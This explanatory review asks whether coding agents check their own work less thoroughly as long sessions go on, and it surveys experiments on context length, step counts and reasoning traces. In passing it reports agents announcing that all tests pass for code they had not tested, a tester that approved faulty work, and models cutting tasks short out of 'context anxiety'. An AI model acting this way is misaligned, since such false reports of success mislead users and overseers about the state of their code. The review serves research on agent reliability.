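# How coding agents' checking of their own work changes over long sessions

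## What checking its own work means for a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it decides to stop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A programmer types a request such as "fix the login bug", and minutes later the agent reports that it has changed the code and that the tests pass. Before reporting, it usually checks its work by running the project's tests, writing new ones, rereading the code or going over its reasoning again. All of these count as self-verification.

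Many programmers who work with an agent for hours in one conversation say that it checks its work less thoroughly as the session goes on. They say it writes fewer assertions, skips edge cases and announces success too early. Testing that complaint requires knowing what counts as checking and what else has changed by the time the programmer notices.

### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the model's tools, manages the text that the model sees and decides when a run ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's agent. The harness sends its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's message to the server that runs the model. The server arranges them into one text, the prompt, and converts it into tokens, which are numbered chunks of text, often a short word or part of one. The model then produces either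 a tool call, such as a command to run, or a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message without calling a tool, which ends the turn.

The prompt keeps growing as the conversation continues. When the user types a second request, the harness sends it along with the first request, every command the agent ran, the results and the agent's closing message. A session is one continuous conversation, including this accumulated history. Researchers mostly study trajectories, which are the recorded sequences of messages, actions and tool results.

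A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, counting both what it reads and what it writes. The context length is the number of tokens in the window at a given moment. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's recent models have a window of 1 million tokens, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 200,000.

The user's words take up little of the context. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a walkthrough with representative token counts, about 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything. The user's request to fix a bug that logs users out takes 45 tokens. Reading four files takes 6,900, the test output 1,200 and the closing summary 400. With the edits and some smaller items, the whole task adds roughly 11,800 tokens. Eight such tasks would bring the context to about 100,000 tokens, half of the older window and a tenth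 of the newer one.

When the context window is nearly full, the harness can replace older parts of the history with a summary, which is called compaction. Accuracy may drop well before then, because models tend to do worse on the same task as their input gets longer, an effect called context rot.

### Where checking enters

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides a coding agent's loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. An agent asked to fix failing tests might run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the suite again.

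That last run is a tool call like any other, and the basic loop doesn't require the model to make it. Anthropic's guide to best practices says, "Claude stops when the work looks done." If the model writes its closing message instead of a test command, the turn ends without a check. A user can change that by setting up a checkpoint, a fixed point at which a check must pass before the agent may continue or finish. (Claude Code also uses "checkpoint" to mean a saved copy of the files.) Another option is a fresh-context reviewer, a model that reviews the work without having seen the session that produced it. It often runs as a subagent, a separate model call with its own context window that the main agent starts for one job.

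Without such additions, the model decides again at every step whether to check, based on the whole session history so far. The length of a session could therefore affect that decision. The same request might come after 8,000 tokens of other text in the morning and after 100,000 in the afternoon.

A self-test is a test that the agent chooses or writes, and then runs itself. It is green if it passes and red if it fails. To learn whether the work is correct, researchers afterwards run hidden tests, which the agent never sees. A false green is a self-test that passes even though the hidden tests fail.

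### Four parts of rigor

"The checking got worse" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own measure.

Amount is how often the agent checks its work. One can measure it by counting test runs per request, or by calculating the share of edits that the agent followed with a test run. Amount is the easiest part of checking to measure because the trajectory records every command. Rereading and rethinking are harder to detect, so counting commands understates how often the agent does them.

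Coverage is the share of requirements and edge cases that the agent's checks exercise. If a request implies six behaviors and the agent's tests exercise three, coverage is one half. Programmers also use the word for the share of code lines that run during a test, but a test can run every line of a function without trying the input that makes the function fail.

Strength is whether an assertion could fail if the code were wrong. A researcher can measure it by planting faults in correct code and counting how many make the agent's tests fail. A test can look fine on amount and coverage and still be weak. Dan Luu describes examples from September 2026, when he had agents write an implementation of the Zstd compression format. A Zstd decoder must read certain bits in the reverse of the order the encoder wrote them, and agents often got this backwards. One agent identified the risk and wrote a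 test for it, but chose a palindromic input, so both orders gave the same result. Other agents tested a format with four parallel streams by making all four identical, so the tests could not reveal a mix-up between them.

Use of the result concerns whether the agent acts on a failure and whether its final report matches the evidence. Anthropic describes an early Claude-based tester that found real faults in another agent's application, then decided they weren't serious and approved the work anyway. The report matters as much as the repair because the user may see little else. In the walkthrough of the logout bug, the terminal shows a pass count and a closing "All tests pass", while the 1,200 tokens of test output go only to the model.

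Poor coverage and poor strength both lead to false greens, where the checks pass even though the work is wrong. With poor use, a check fails and the failure appears in the trajectory, but the agent continues without addressing it.

### One session, two requests

Here is an invented case. A programmer spends an afternoon building an online shop with an agent. Request 1 is: "Shipping costs €4.90, but orders of €50 or more ship free." Request 8, about three hours later, is: "Take 10% off orders of €100 or more." The shop stores prices in cents. For request 1 the agent writes this test:

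```python
def test_free_shipping_starts_at_50_euros():
    assert shipping_fee(4999) == 490
    assert shipping_fee(5000) == 0
```

For request 8 it writes this one:

```python
def test_discount():
    print(discounted_total(12000))
```

Suppose the agent first wrote "more than" both times where the request said "or more", a very common mistake. The shipping test fails at exactly €50. The discount test still passes, and would pass even if the function returned zero, because it contains no assertion and can fail only if the code crashes. Pytest, the usual Python test runner, also hides the printed output of passing tests by default, so the printed number may never reach the model.

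| Part of rigor | Request 1 | Request 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Three test runs, the last one after the final edit | One test run, before the final edit |
| Coverage | One order just below the limit and one exactly on it | One order well above the limit; nothing at €100 |
| Strength | Fails if free shipping starts at the wrong amount | Passes whatever total the function returns |
| Use of the result | The agent reads the red result, corrects the comparison, reruns the test and reports what it ran | The agent reports "all tests pass" about code it has edited since |

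Request 8 is worse than request 1 in every row, but real sessions are less uniform. If the agent had run the discount test ten times for request 8, the amount of checking would be higher than for request 1, and the shop would still charge the wrong price at €100. The project may also have a good test suite from earlier requests by then, and one run of that suite can be a better check than several runs of a new test. In that case, a count of test commands would show a decline in checking where there was none.

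### The claim, stated precisely

Users complain that, given the same model, the same harness and equally demanding requests, an agent does at least one of the four parts of checking less rigorously late in a session than early in it. They often go from describing this decline to explaining it without noticing, by attributing it to the accumulated context.

"Late" is also ambiguous. A session can be long because one request takes hundreds of tool calls or because the user makes many requests in a row. Each request in such a series is called a stage, and the agent builds on its own earlier code to complete it. An agent might stay careful throughout a single long repair but become less careful from stage to stage, or the reverse.

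The explanation is the harder half, because several other things grow along with the context:

- The number of steps. Every edit and every command is another chance to make a mistake or to lose track of a requirement, and this would be so even if the history took up no room.
- The difficulty of the remaining work. Programmers tend to ask for the simple parts first. If one of the requests in between added vouchers, the agent must work out for request 8 whether a €105 order with a €10 voucher still earns the discount, whereas request 1 had nothing to interact with.
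- Undetected earlier errors. The agent builds on its own code. If that code is wrong, and an earlier self-test has recorded the wrong output as the expected one, later checks start from a false standard.
- The model's belief that it is running out of room. An agent that treats its window as nearly full may cut its checks short, whether or not the window is in fact nearly full.

Developers have seen the last item in practice. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes a model that took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its window was almost full, even with plenty of room left. This is informally called context anxiety, which *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) defines as worry about finishing within the token limit when there are enough tokens. "Worry" and "belief" here refer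 to what a model writes and does, and the argument doesn't require the model to feel anything.

How much this matters depends on the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a habit of wrapping up early and that Claude Opus 4.5 did not. The habit persists in some newer models, though. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) uses the same name for models that compact their history while much of their budget is still free.

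The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is context length, starting a new session should help. If it is inherited errors, a new session won't remove them, because the faulty code and misleading tests will still be there. If later requests are simply harder, the problem isn't caused by the session's age.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Someone with access to a thousand recorded sessions could plot test runs per request against context length and draw a line through the points. Suppose, for simplicity, that each factor adds to or subtracts from the number of test runs in a straight-line way. The slope of that line would then be

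slope = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + c₄d₄

where b is the true effect of one more token of context. Each c is the effect of one of the other four factors on the number of test runs, and each d is how much that factor typically rises with one more token. Since every d is likely to be above zero, the slope can be negative when b is zero.

The number of test runs per request can also rise over a session while checking gets worse. When the work is harder, more tests fail, and the agent runs them again after each attempted repair. An agent that ran three tests for request 1 and nine for request 8 may have been more careful or just stuck. The long sessions in a log are also not a fair sample, because users abandon some sessions when things go badly and prolong others for the same reason.

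The usual statistical fix is to measure the other factors and adjust for them. Igbinedion and colleagues can do this for difficulty because they use the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which n disks require exactly 2ⁿ − 1 moves. They compare attempts with the same number of disks and adjust for differences between models. Requests to a coding agent have no such measure of difficulty. Undetected errors are even harder to measure because they are, by definition, missing from the agent's own account of the session, and a researcher needs hidden tests at every stage to find them.

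### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better way is to fix the request and vary the history. The experimenter saves a project at one point, writes one request with hidden tests, and gives the same agent that request many times, each time with a randomly assigned history. Many runs are necessary because the same model can respond differently to the same prompt.

| Suspected cause | What the experimenter varies | What stays the same |
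|---|---|---|
| Context length | How much unrelated text precedes the request | Code, request, number of earlier steps, displayed room |
| Number of steps | Many short tool calls or a few long ones in the history | Code, request, total tokens |
| Difficulty | Which of several independent requests comes last | Position in the session, context length |
| Earlier errors | The agent's own earlier code or a corrected version of it | Request, context length, number of steps |
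| Belief about room | The amount of remaining room that the harness displays | Code, request, actual context length |

The bottom row is more practical than it looks. Anthropic documents that some Claude models receive a message after every tool call giving the tokens used and the tokens left, and an experimenter who controls the harness could try displaying a different figure. Cognition did something similar as an engineering fix. It switched on a 1-million-token window but capped actual use at 200,000, and says the model then behaved normally. This was not a controlled trial, but it shows that an experimenter can change how much room a model appears to have without changing how much text it has read. Anthropic's newest models do not receive these messages, so the experimenter would have to give them an explicit budget.

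For every run, the experimenter would score all four parts by counting the checks, comparing them with a list of requirements, planting faults to see whether the self-tests catch them, and comparing the final report with the recorded output. The unrelated pages from another project may be easier for a model to ignore than a real history, which contains the agent's own decisions, the user's corrections and repeated announcements that everything works. If checking didn't get worse after the unrelated pages, length alone would probably not explain a decline in real sessions, but what the agent had earlier written about its own work still could. Testing that would require real histories of equal length, some with the earlier announcements of success and some without.

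## Accuracy on long inputs and over many steps

Context length is the easiest of the five suspected causes to vary by itself. Researchers have done this many times, mostly outside coding, but they score models' answers rather than their checks of their own work. The results are still relevant to the complaint, because an agent checking its code has to find the requirement and work out what the code should do, and a long prompt could interfere with both.

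### The same question in a longer prompt

The name "context rot" became common after Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), in which Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber tested 18 models. Chroma makes retrieval software, which finds relevant passages in a large collection so that a model doesn't have to read all of it. The company therefore gains if developers distrust long prompts, but it released its code, so others can repeat the tests. The models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all have successors, so the study is better evidence about which kinds of text cause trouble than about how much trouble a current model has.

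Most of the tests build on a standard one called needle in a haystack. The experimenter puts one sentence, the needle, into a long document, the haystack, and asks a question that only the needle answers. The needle usually repeats words from the question, so models can find it by matching words, and they score almost perfectly. The Chroma researchers instead wrote eight needles per question, some close to its wording and some far from it. They measured closeness with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with nearly the same meaning have a similarity close to 1. The needles' similarity to the question ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for a question about essays and from 0.521 to 0.829 for one about research papers.

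With short inputs, the stronger models found even needles whose wording was only loosely related to the question. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster for these needles than for ones worded more like the question. The needle and the question stayed the same at every length, so the difficulty of matching them can't explain the fall. The needle's position in the document made no notable difference. Chroma plots accuracy as curves whose steepness varies by model and gives no single summary number.

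In programming, a request and the code that implements it often share no words. In the online shop, the user says "orders of €100 or more" and the code has `total > 10000`. An agent that checks the comparison has to connect the two, which may be hours apart in the session.

Another experiment added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle without answering the question. If the question asks for the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor might give a professor's advice, or advice that the speaker no longer believes in. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the input. When they failed, Claude models tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Coding sessions often produce distractors, such as when a user sets the free shipping minimum at €40 and later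 moves it to €50, which leaves both figures in the history.

All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the haystack into random order. This is hard to explain, since one would expect a stray sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay, and Chroma offers no mechanism. The choice of filler therefore affects the result, which is another reason for caution with experiments that imitate a long session by adding unrelated pages.

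The researchers also tested models on 306 questions about long chat histories, giving them either the whole history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with only the relevant parts. Letting the models reason before answering raised both scores but didn't eliminate the gap. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did. With the whole history, a model must both find the facts and reason about them, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at either.

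In the simplest test, text replication, the model must copy a list that repeats one word, such as "apple", with a single odd word, such as "apples", somewhere in it. The lists ran from 25 to 10,000 words, with 1,090 combinations of length and position for each of seven word pairs. The score is based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the copy into the original, relative to its length. Every model got worse as the lists grew. Models placed the odd word most accurately when it came near the beginning. Some kept writing the repeated word until they hit their output limit. Gemini models began to produce words that weren't in the list, typically starting at 500 to 750 words.

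In this test, unlike the needle tests, a longer input gives the model more work to do. But if the model made errors at a constant rate per word, its score would stay roughly flat, so the decline isn't only due to more chances for error. A single error can make the rest of the output wrong. In one respect, this is the Chroma test most like an agent's session, because a large part of the context is the model's own output.

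### Losses when the model can recite everything

A model that answers a long prompt wrongly may have failed to find the relevant text, or found it and failed to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to measure only the second failure. They took short problems that models usually solve, split each into evidence and question, and put filler between the two. The problems were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, sums of a few variables, and small programming exercises from HumanEval. For the programming exercises, the evidence was the start of a function with a description of what it should do.

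To test retrieval, the researchers asked the model in a separate call to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted only exact matches. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as well as it did without filler, but its accuracy in answering the same problems dropped by 24.2%.

The filler in that test was a set of essays, which might have distracted the model. Du and colleagues therefore reduced the distraction in stages:

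- They replaced the essays with blank space. In one example the problem states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 plus 46. With no filler the model answers 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question it restates every fact correctly, works out that x2 is 100, and then concludes that x3 is impossible to determine.
- They masked the filler, so that the model's attention, the mechanism through which it draws on earlier tokens, could reach only the evidence and the question. The filler's one remaining effect was to put distance between them. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score on the programming exercises fell from 57.3% to 7.3%, and that of Mistral-7B, another small open model, from 34.8% to 26.9%.
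- They moved the evidence next to the question and put the blank space in front of both, which removed the distance. Llama still lost up to 20 percentage points and Mistral up to 17.

The paper's conclusion that length alone lowers accuracy is plausible, but no single test removes both the filler and the distance. Masking may also have caused some of the loss itself, because it creates an input that models don't normally receive. Llama lost 50 points on the programming exercises with masked filler but only 19.4 with visible blanks.

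Larger models lost less accuracy, and their losses did not grow steadily with input length. GPT-4o scored 68.3% on the programming exercises with no added spaces, the same with 15,000 and 3.1 points lower with 30,000. Gemini 2.0 started at 86.0% and scored 11.0 points lower with 7,500 spaces, but only 1.8 points lower with 30,000. Gemini's score on school mathematics rose. The agent in the logout-bug walkthrough would pass 30,000 tokens after two such repairs, so these tests cover only the start of an afternoon's session.

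The recitation test shows that a model can reproduce the evidence when asked, but not whether it uses that evidence when solving the problem. A coding agent might likewise quote a requirement perfectly and still write a test that ignores it.

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem from that recitation alone in a new, short prompt. On school mathematics problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essay text, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to its 70.6% without padding. GPT-4o gained at most about four points on a standard long-context benchmark, where its baseline was already high. The method depends on a correct recitation, and a school problem is easier to recite correctly than the requirements of a half-built shop.

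### What newer models score

AI labs test long inputs mostly with MRCR v2, a harder variant of the needle-in-a-haystack test. The model reads a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests and must return the answer to a specific one, such as the third of eight, so finding an answer that merely looks right is not enough.

The scores have risen a great deal. R&D World cites Google's own evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, as 77% at 128,000 tokens and 26.3% at 1 million. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% at 1 million tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, gives these figures for the version with eight similar requests:

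| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

The company made these measurements itself and reports each at the reasoning effort that gave the best score. The table's columns for rival models are blank. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that Astra's successor was released on November 17, 2026.

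Progress hasn't been steady. All Things How, a how-to site that attributes its figures to Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored well below its predecessor on MRCR v2, a test of retrieval from long texts. It scored 59.2% against 91.9% with 256,000 tokens, and 32.2% against 78.3% with 1 million. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software projects, the newer model scored higher, at 64.3% against 53.4%. If the figures are right, a model can get better at programming while getting worse at finding things in a very long text, so a retrieval score is not a sound measure of a coding agent's reliability.

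GraphWalks, another common test, requires more than finding information. The model receives a network of thousands of links and must list the points reachable from a given start. For networks longer than 128,000 tokens, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists Claude Mythos Preview at 80.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.5% and GPT-5.5 at 45.4%. A longer network also requires a larger search, as Chroma points out, so these scores reflect both input length and task difficulty.

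Astra retrieves almost perfectly, so we can't assume that the 2025 losses apply to the newest models. This is a weaker reason to doubt that the losses Du and colleagues measured still apply, since their models could also retrieve almost perfectly.

### Steps against tokens

Tokens and steps increase together in an agent's session. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to pull them apart. She starts from simple arithmetic. If each step of a task succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, and the task needs H steps in a row, then the whole task succeeds with probability

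success = r^H

H is called the horizon. With r = 0.98, an agent completes 96% of two-step tasks but 52% of 32-step tasks, even though its reliability per step stays the same. This formula fitted the data better than the alternatives in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task that Mittal tested.

In the first of the four tasks, the agent keeps account balances through a series of transactions. In the second it tracks a variable through reassignments, and in the third it applies edits to a short text. In the fourth, ToolQA, the agent follows a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link, and it can't plan ahead because each link reveals only the next. None of the tasks involves coding. The nine models ranged from a very small open one to DeepSeek-V3 and included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are far behind current systems.

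For the first three tasks, Mittal gave the agent the same operations under three conditions. Their names are easy to misread.

- Natural: one instruction per turn, with the full history in view.
- Compressed: the same instructions over the same number of turns, but the agent sees only a recent stretch of the history plus a carried-over record of the current state.
- Padded: all instructions at once, in a single turn. Despite the name, this condition adds no filler.

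She reports how fast success falls as a logit slope. A logit expresses a probability p as the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The slope is the change in the logit (the natural log of the odds) each time the horizon doubles. It was −0.44 in the natural condition, −0.69 in the compressed condition and −0.40 in the padded condition. In the natural condition, each doubling therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^−0.44, or about 0.64. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time at two steps, its odds are 4 to 1. At four steps they fall to about 2.6 to 1, which is a 72% chance of success. In the compressed condition, the odds halve with each doubling.

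Here is the same calculation up to 32 steps. It assumes a common starting point of 80% to make the slopes comparable, and the percentages are not Mittal's measurements.

| Steps | Natural (−0.44) | Compressed (−0.69) | Padded (−0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 72% | 67% | 73% |
| 8 | 62% | 50% | 64% |
| 16 | 52% | 34% | 55% |
| 32 | 41% | 20% | 45% |

The natural and compressed slopes differ significantly (p = 3 × 10⁻⁶), while the natural and padded slopes do not. In the real data, the padded condition started lower than the natural one and then fell at about the same rate. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps, rather than context length, drives the decline, because shortening the context made results worse.

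The evidence that the number of steps affects accuracy is good, but the case that length does not is weak. Compression shortens the context but also discards information, and Mittal notes that the agent loses its own earlier reasoning when the history shrinks. The steeper slope may therefore reflect the missing material. Du and colleagues got the opposite result from a shorter prompt because theirs kept everything the problem required. To test length, Mittal would have needed a condition with the same steps and more text, and none of the three provides it. The paper also gives no token counts. Thirty-two short instructions probably take up far less room than the 30,000 tokens at which Du and colleagues saw their largest losses, so the two studies may not cover the same range of lengths.

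Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. Earlier errors may explain this drop without any increase in carelessness. The first error tended to come about a third of the way in, and agents rarely recovered. A wrong balance carries into every later line of the ledger, much as an undetected error in code affects later work.

Accuracy fell most steeply on ToolQA. GPT-4o-mini followed the chain correctly in every attempt at four links, 20% of attempts at eight and 7% at sixteen. Qwen2.5-72B's success rates at the same lengths were 100%, 87% and 13%. No model succeeded in more than a third of attempts at sixteen links. The percentages are consistent with 15 attempts per model at each length, so each is a rough estimate. Mittal didn't run the three context conditions on this task. Her projections for well-known benchmarks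 are unreliable, because she gives 42% success at eight steps from an average r of 0.61, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

If a coding agent runs a good test after each edit and repairs what fails, an early mistake doesn't have to spoil everything after it. The multiplication formula describes an agent that never notices its errors, which is roughly what happens in a session where checks pass on faulty work.

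### When the program itself makes testing harder

A check can also get harder because the code under test has grown. In *WITNESSGYM*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined whether a coding agent can write a test that exposes a known bug, a skill close to self-testing. Such a test, which they call a witness, must set up the right objects, call the right functions with the right input and fail visibly because of the bug.

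The researchers took six Java projects with existing test suites and recorded which functions each test ran. A coding agent then inserted a bug into one of those functions. They kept a case only if the test passed on the original code and exposed the bug in the altered code. They then removed the contents of that test and asked agents to write a replacement. Each agent received the project, a description of the bug type and the bug's location, and had up to three attempts. The best of six agents, Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded in 68.9% of attempted validations across a sample of 900 cases.

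Qi and colleagues divided 400 cases of one bug type into four groups by what they call execution-context length. In this type of bug, a condition accepts the wrong inputs or rejects the right ones. All six agents succeeded less often in the longest group than in the shortest. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of the shortest cases, 76% and 64% of the next two groups, and 52% of the longest. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 76% in the shortest group to 40% in the longest.

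"Execution context" here means the set of distinct functions in the project's own code that the original test passes through when it runs, not the contents of a context window. Short cases involve 1 to 40 functions and long ones 121 to 150. Every case starts from a clean copy of the project with no earlier requests, so the result is about the difficulty of the test and can't show that agents test worse as a session goes on.

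Longer inputs could still account for part of the fall. An agent that has to understand 130 functions will probably read more code before it writes its test, and the study doesn't separate the effect of that extra reading from the effect of the extra reasoning. The list of functions that agents received as a hint in the runs above also lengthens the prompt, but it doesn't explain the fall, because Codex still fell from 80% to 48% when Qi and colleagues ran the cases without the list.

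Later requests in a session tend to bring this kind of difficulty, and an agent with a fresh context would face it too. The agents in WitnessGym even had an advantage over an agent testing its own code, which doesn't know whether there is a bug, because they knew what the bug was and its location.

### What a check takes from the context

In the earlier example of the shop's discount request, if vouchers are already in place, the agent needs the requirement, the earlier decision about whether to subtract a voucher before comparing the total with a threshold, and the output of the test it has just run to test the discount properly. A long session can interfere with the agent's use of each in a different way.

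The requirement is recent at the start of request 8 and moves further back in the context with every tool call. In a request that takes hundreds of calls, it may end up 100,000 tokens before the test that should enforce it. Current frontier models can probably still retrieve it at that distance. The larger risk, which the recitation test does not rule out, is that a model writes the test without retrieving the requirement. The discount test that never tries €100 would be a typical result.

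The agent is more likely to lose track of the earlier decision. The user may have stated it only once, two hours ago, in words that don't appear in the code. If the user has since changed it, the old version remains in the history as a distractor. OpenAI says that its earlier models sometimes treated a new message in the middle of a task as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints. OpenAI makes this claim to promote Astra, but it is consistent with the distractor experiments. The harness can also delete the decision when it summarizes the history. The agent can reopen the code to see how it handles vouchers, but if that code is wrong, the new test will repeat the error and pass anyway.

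The latest test output is at the end of the prompt, which is the best position for it. It is easy to find there, though Llama and Mistral lost accuracy even with the evidence next to the question. The session also contains older outputs that look almost the same, such as a "12 passed" from before the last edit. An agent that mistakes one of these for the latest result fails to use the result correctly and will report success for code it hasn't tested. MRCR v2 comes close to measuring this mistake, and Astra's score suggests that the newest models rarely make it when asked directly for the right item.

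These losses in accuracy don't imply that agents check their work less often, since an agent whose tests fail more often may also run them more often. In one experiment on reasoning problems, however, a long prompt also made a model less inclined to recheck its work.

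## An experiment in which long prompts reduced double-checking

Many current models write out their reasoning in a trace before they answer. The trace often continues after the model has found an answer. For example, the model may write "But let me check once more", then repeat the calculation another way or examine a special case. Researchers can therefore observe self-verification in the trace without tools or test suites. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models the same problems with and without other text in the prompt. The traces were shorter when the prompt included other text, mostly because the models wrote less after finding their first answer.

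### The same problem in four settings

The researchers presented each problem in four ways:

- Baseline: the problem alone.
- Subtask: two independent problems in one prompt, with an instruction to solve them separately.
- Long input: 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labeled as old data, followed by the problem.
- Multi-turn: a conversation about unrelated tasks, followed by the problem.

The researchers chose Shakespeare so that a model could easily recognize the text as irrelevant and wouldn't reason about how it might help. This mostly worked, although in one trace Qwen3-32B wrote that a math problem might come from *Coriolanus*, then dropped the idea.

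The main comparison covers five models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. None is a current frontier model. Each could use up to 80,000 tokens for reasoning, which was enough in all but a few cases, and the researchers excluded those. IMOAnswerBench, the hardest of the mathematics tests, consists of 400 olympiad-style problems with short answers. For three of the models, the results with and without the plays were:

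| Model | Correct, alone | Correct, long input | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, long input | Cut in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 | 43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 | 32% |

With 400 problems, an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The fall in accuracy is therefore less certain for Qwen and Gemma than for gpt-oss, while the cut in reasoning is large for all three. Kimi K2 Thinking was an exception, as the unrelated conversation did not shorten its reasoning on this benchmark.

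Accuracy also dropped when two problems shared a prompt. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's score fell from 82.8% to 68.3% on the first problem and to 65.8% on the second. This condition is harder to interpret than the others because the model has twice as much to do.

The plays themselves might have caused the effect, since Chroma found that the kind of filler affects accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with olympiad lemmas and their proofs for two models. The results hardly changed, with gpt-oss scoring 63.5% using 11,055 reasoning tokens and Qwen3.5-27B scoring 68.0% using 15,465. The lemmas were on the same subject as the problems, but the researchers don't claim that the lemmas helped with any particular problem. The study didn't test prompts filled with text that helps with the current request, which is common in coding sessions.

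### Where the traces got shorter

A shorter trace could mean a more direct solution, so the researchers located the first candidate answer in each trace, the point at which the model first states a result. They used MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems. Subtracting the position of that answer from the total length gives the amount of text that follows it:

| Model | Tokens before the first answer, alone → long input | Tokens after it, alone → long input |
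|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 797 → 698 (−12.4%) | 2,624 → 1,677 (−36.1%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 574 → 516 (−10.1%) | 4,115 → 2,029 (−50.7%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 656 → 638 (−2.7%) | 1,273 → 589 (−53.7%) |

For each model, at least 90% of the reduction in text came after the first answer. The models reached that answer in almost the same number of tokens as before, then stopped sooner.

Text after the first answer can include checking, a restatement of the result or a new attempt at the problem. The researchers therefore labeled the parts of 500 Qwen3-32B traces per condition by function, with categories such as fact retrieval, active computation, uncertainty management and final answer emission, and counted how often each type followed another. The largest change was in what happened right after a final answer. The trace ended immediately after 57% of these statements when the problem stood alone,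 and after 68% when the problem followed the plays.

### The same draft with different text in front of it

This doesn't explain why the model stopped. A trace written after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare might be different from the first line onward, for example tidier or more assertive, and those differences could make the model stop earlier. To rule this out, the researchers kept the trace the same and changed only the text before it.

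The researchers took finished traces from the long-input and multi-turn conditions and deleted the last 64 tokens of the reasoning. They placed each shortened trace after each of several prompts and had the model write the next 64 tokens. For each prompt, they counted how often the model ended its reasoning within those tokens and how often it used words that typically introduce a recheck.

| Inserted text | Reasoning ends | "Wait" | "Alternatively" | "But" | "Maybe" |
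|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 17% | 46% | 23% |
| 128 tokens | 26% | 10% | 11% | 38% | 17% |
| 16,000 tokens | 46% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 9% |

One of the problems asks for the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The answer is 27, which is 8 + 9 + 10. Continuing from the same draft, the model checked negative integers when no text was inserted, considered zero when 128 tokens were inserted, and wrote the final answer and stopped when 16,000 were inserted. Users of coding agents make a similar complaint that edge cases go untested late in a session, though here the answer was right all three times.

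This is the strongest part of the study. The problem, the number of reasoning steps and any errors in the draft were the same in each row, so none of them can explain the difference. That includes the number of steps, which Mittal holds responsible for the decline in her agents' accuracy. Length may not be the only cause. Even 128 tokens, which hardly make a prompt long, raised the share of finished traces by five points, so part of the effect may come from the presence of any unrelated text. Most of the increase, however, came between 128 and 16,000 tokens.

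The researchers repeated the test with two more models and report the same trend, but the results are more mixed. When Gemma 4 31B continued drafts that it had written without any extra text, it finished about the same share with nothing inserted (35.0%) as after a long input (35.5%). Yet long input had shortened Gemma's complete traces on these problems by more than a third. The cause probably acted before the last 64 tokens.

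Earlier conversation had a much clearer effect on Gemma, which finished 60.7% of the same drafts when four unrelated exchanges came before the problem. For Qwen3.5-27B, the share rose from 12.2% with nothing inserted to 14.8% after a long input and 28.8% after four exchanges. This result is a reason to take the complaint seriously, because a series of completed exchanges resembles a working session more than a block of Shakespeare does. It also suggests that token count may not capture everything that matters about a session's history.

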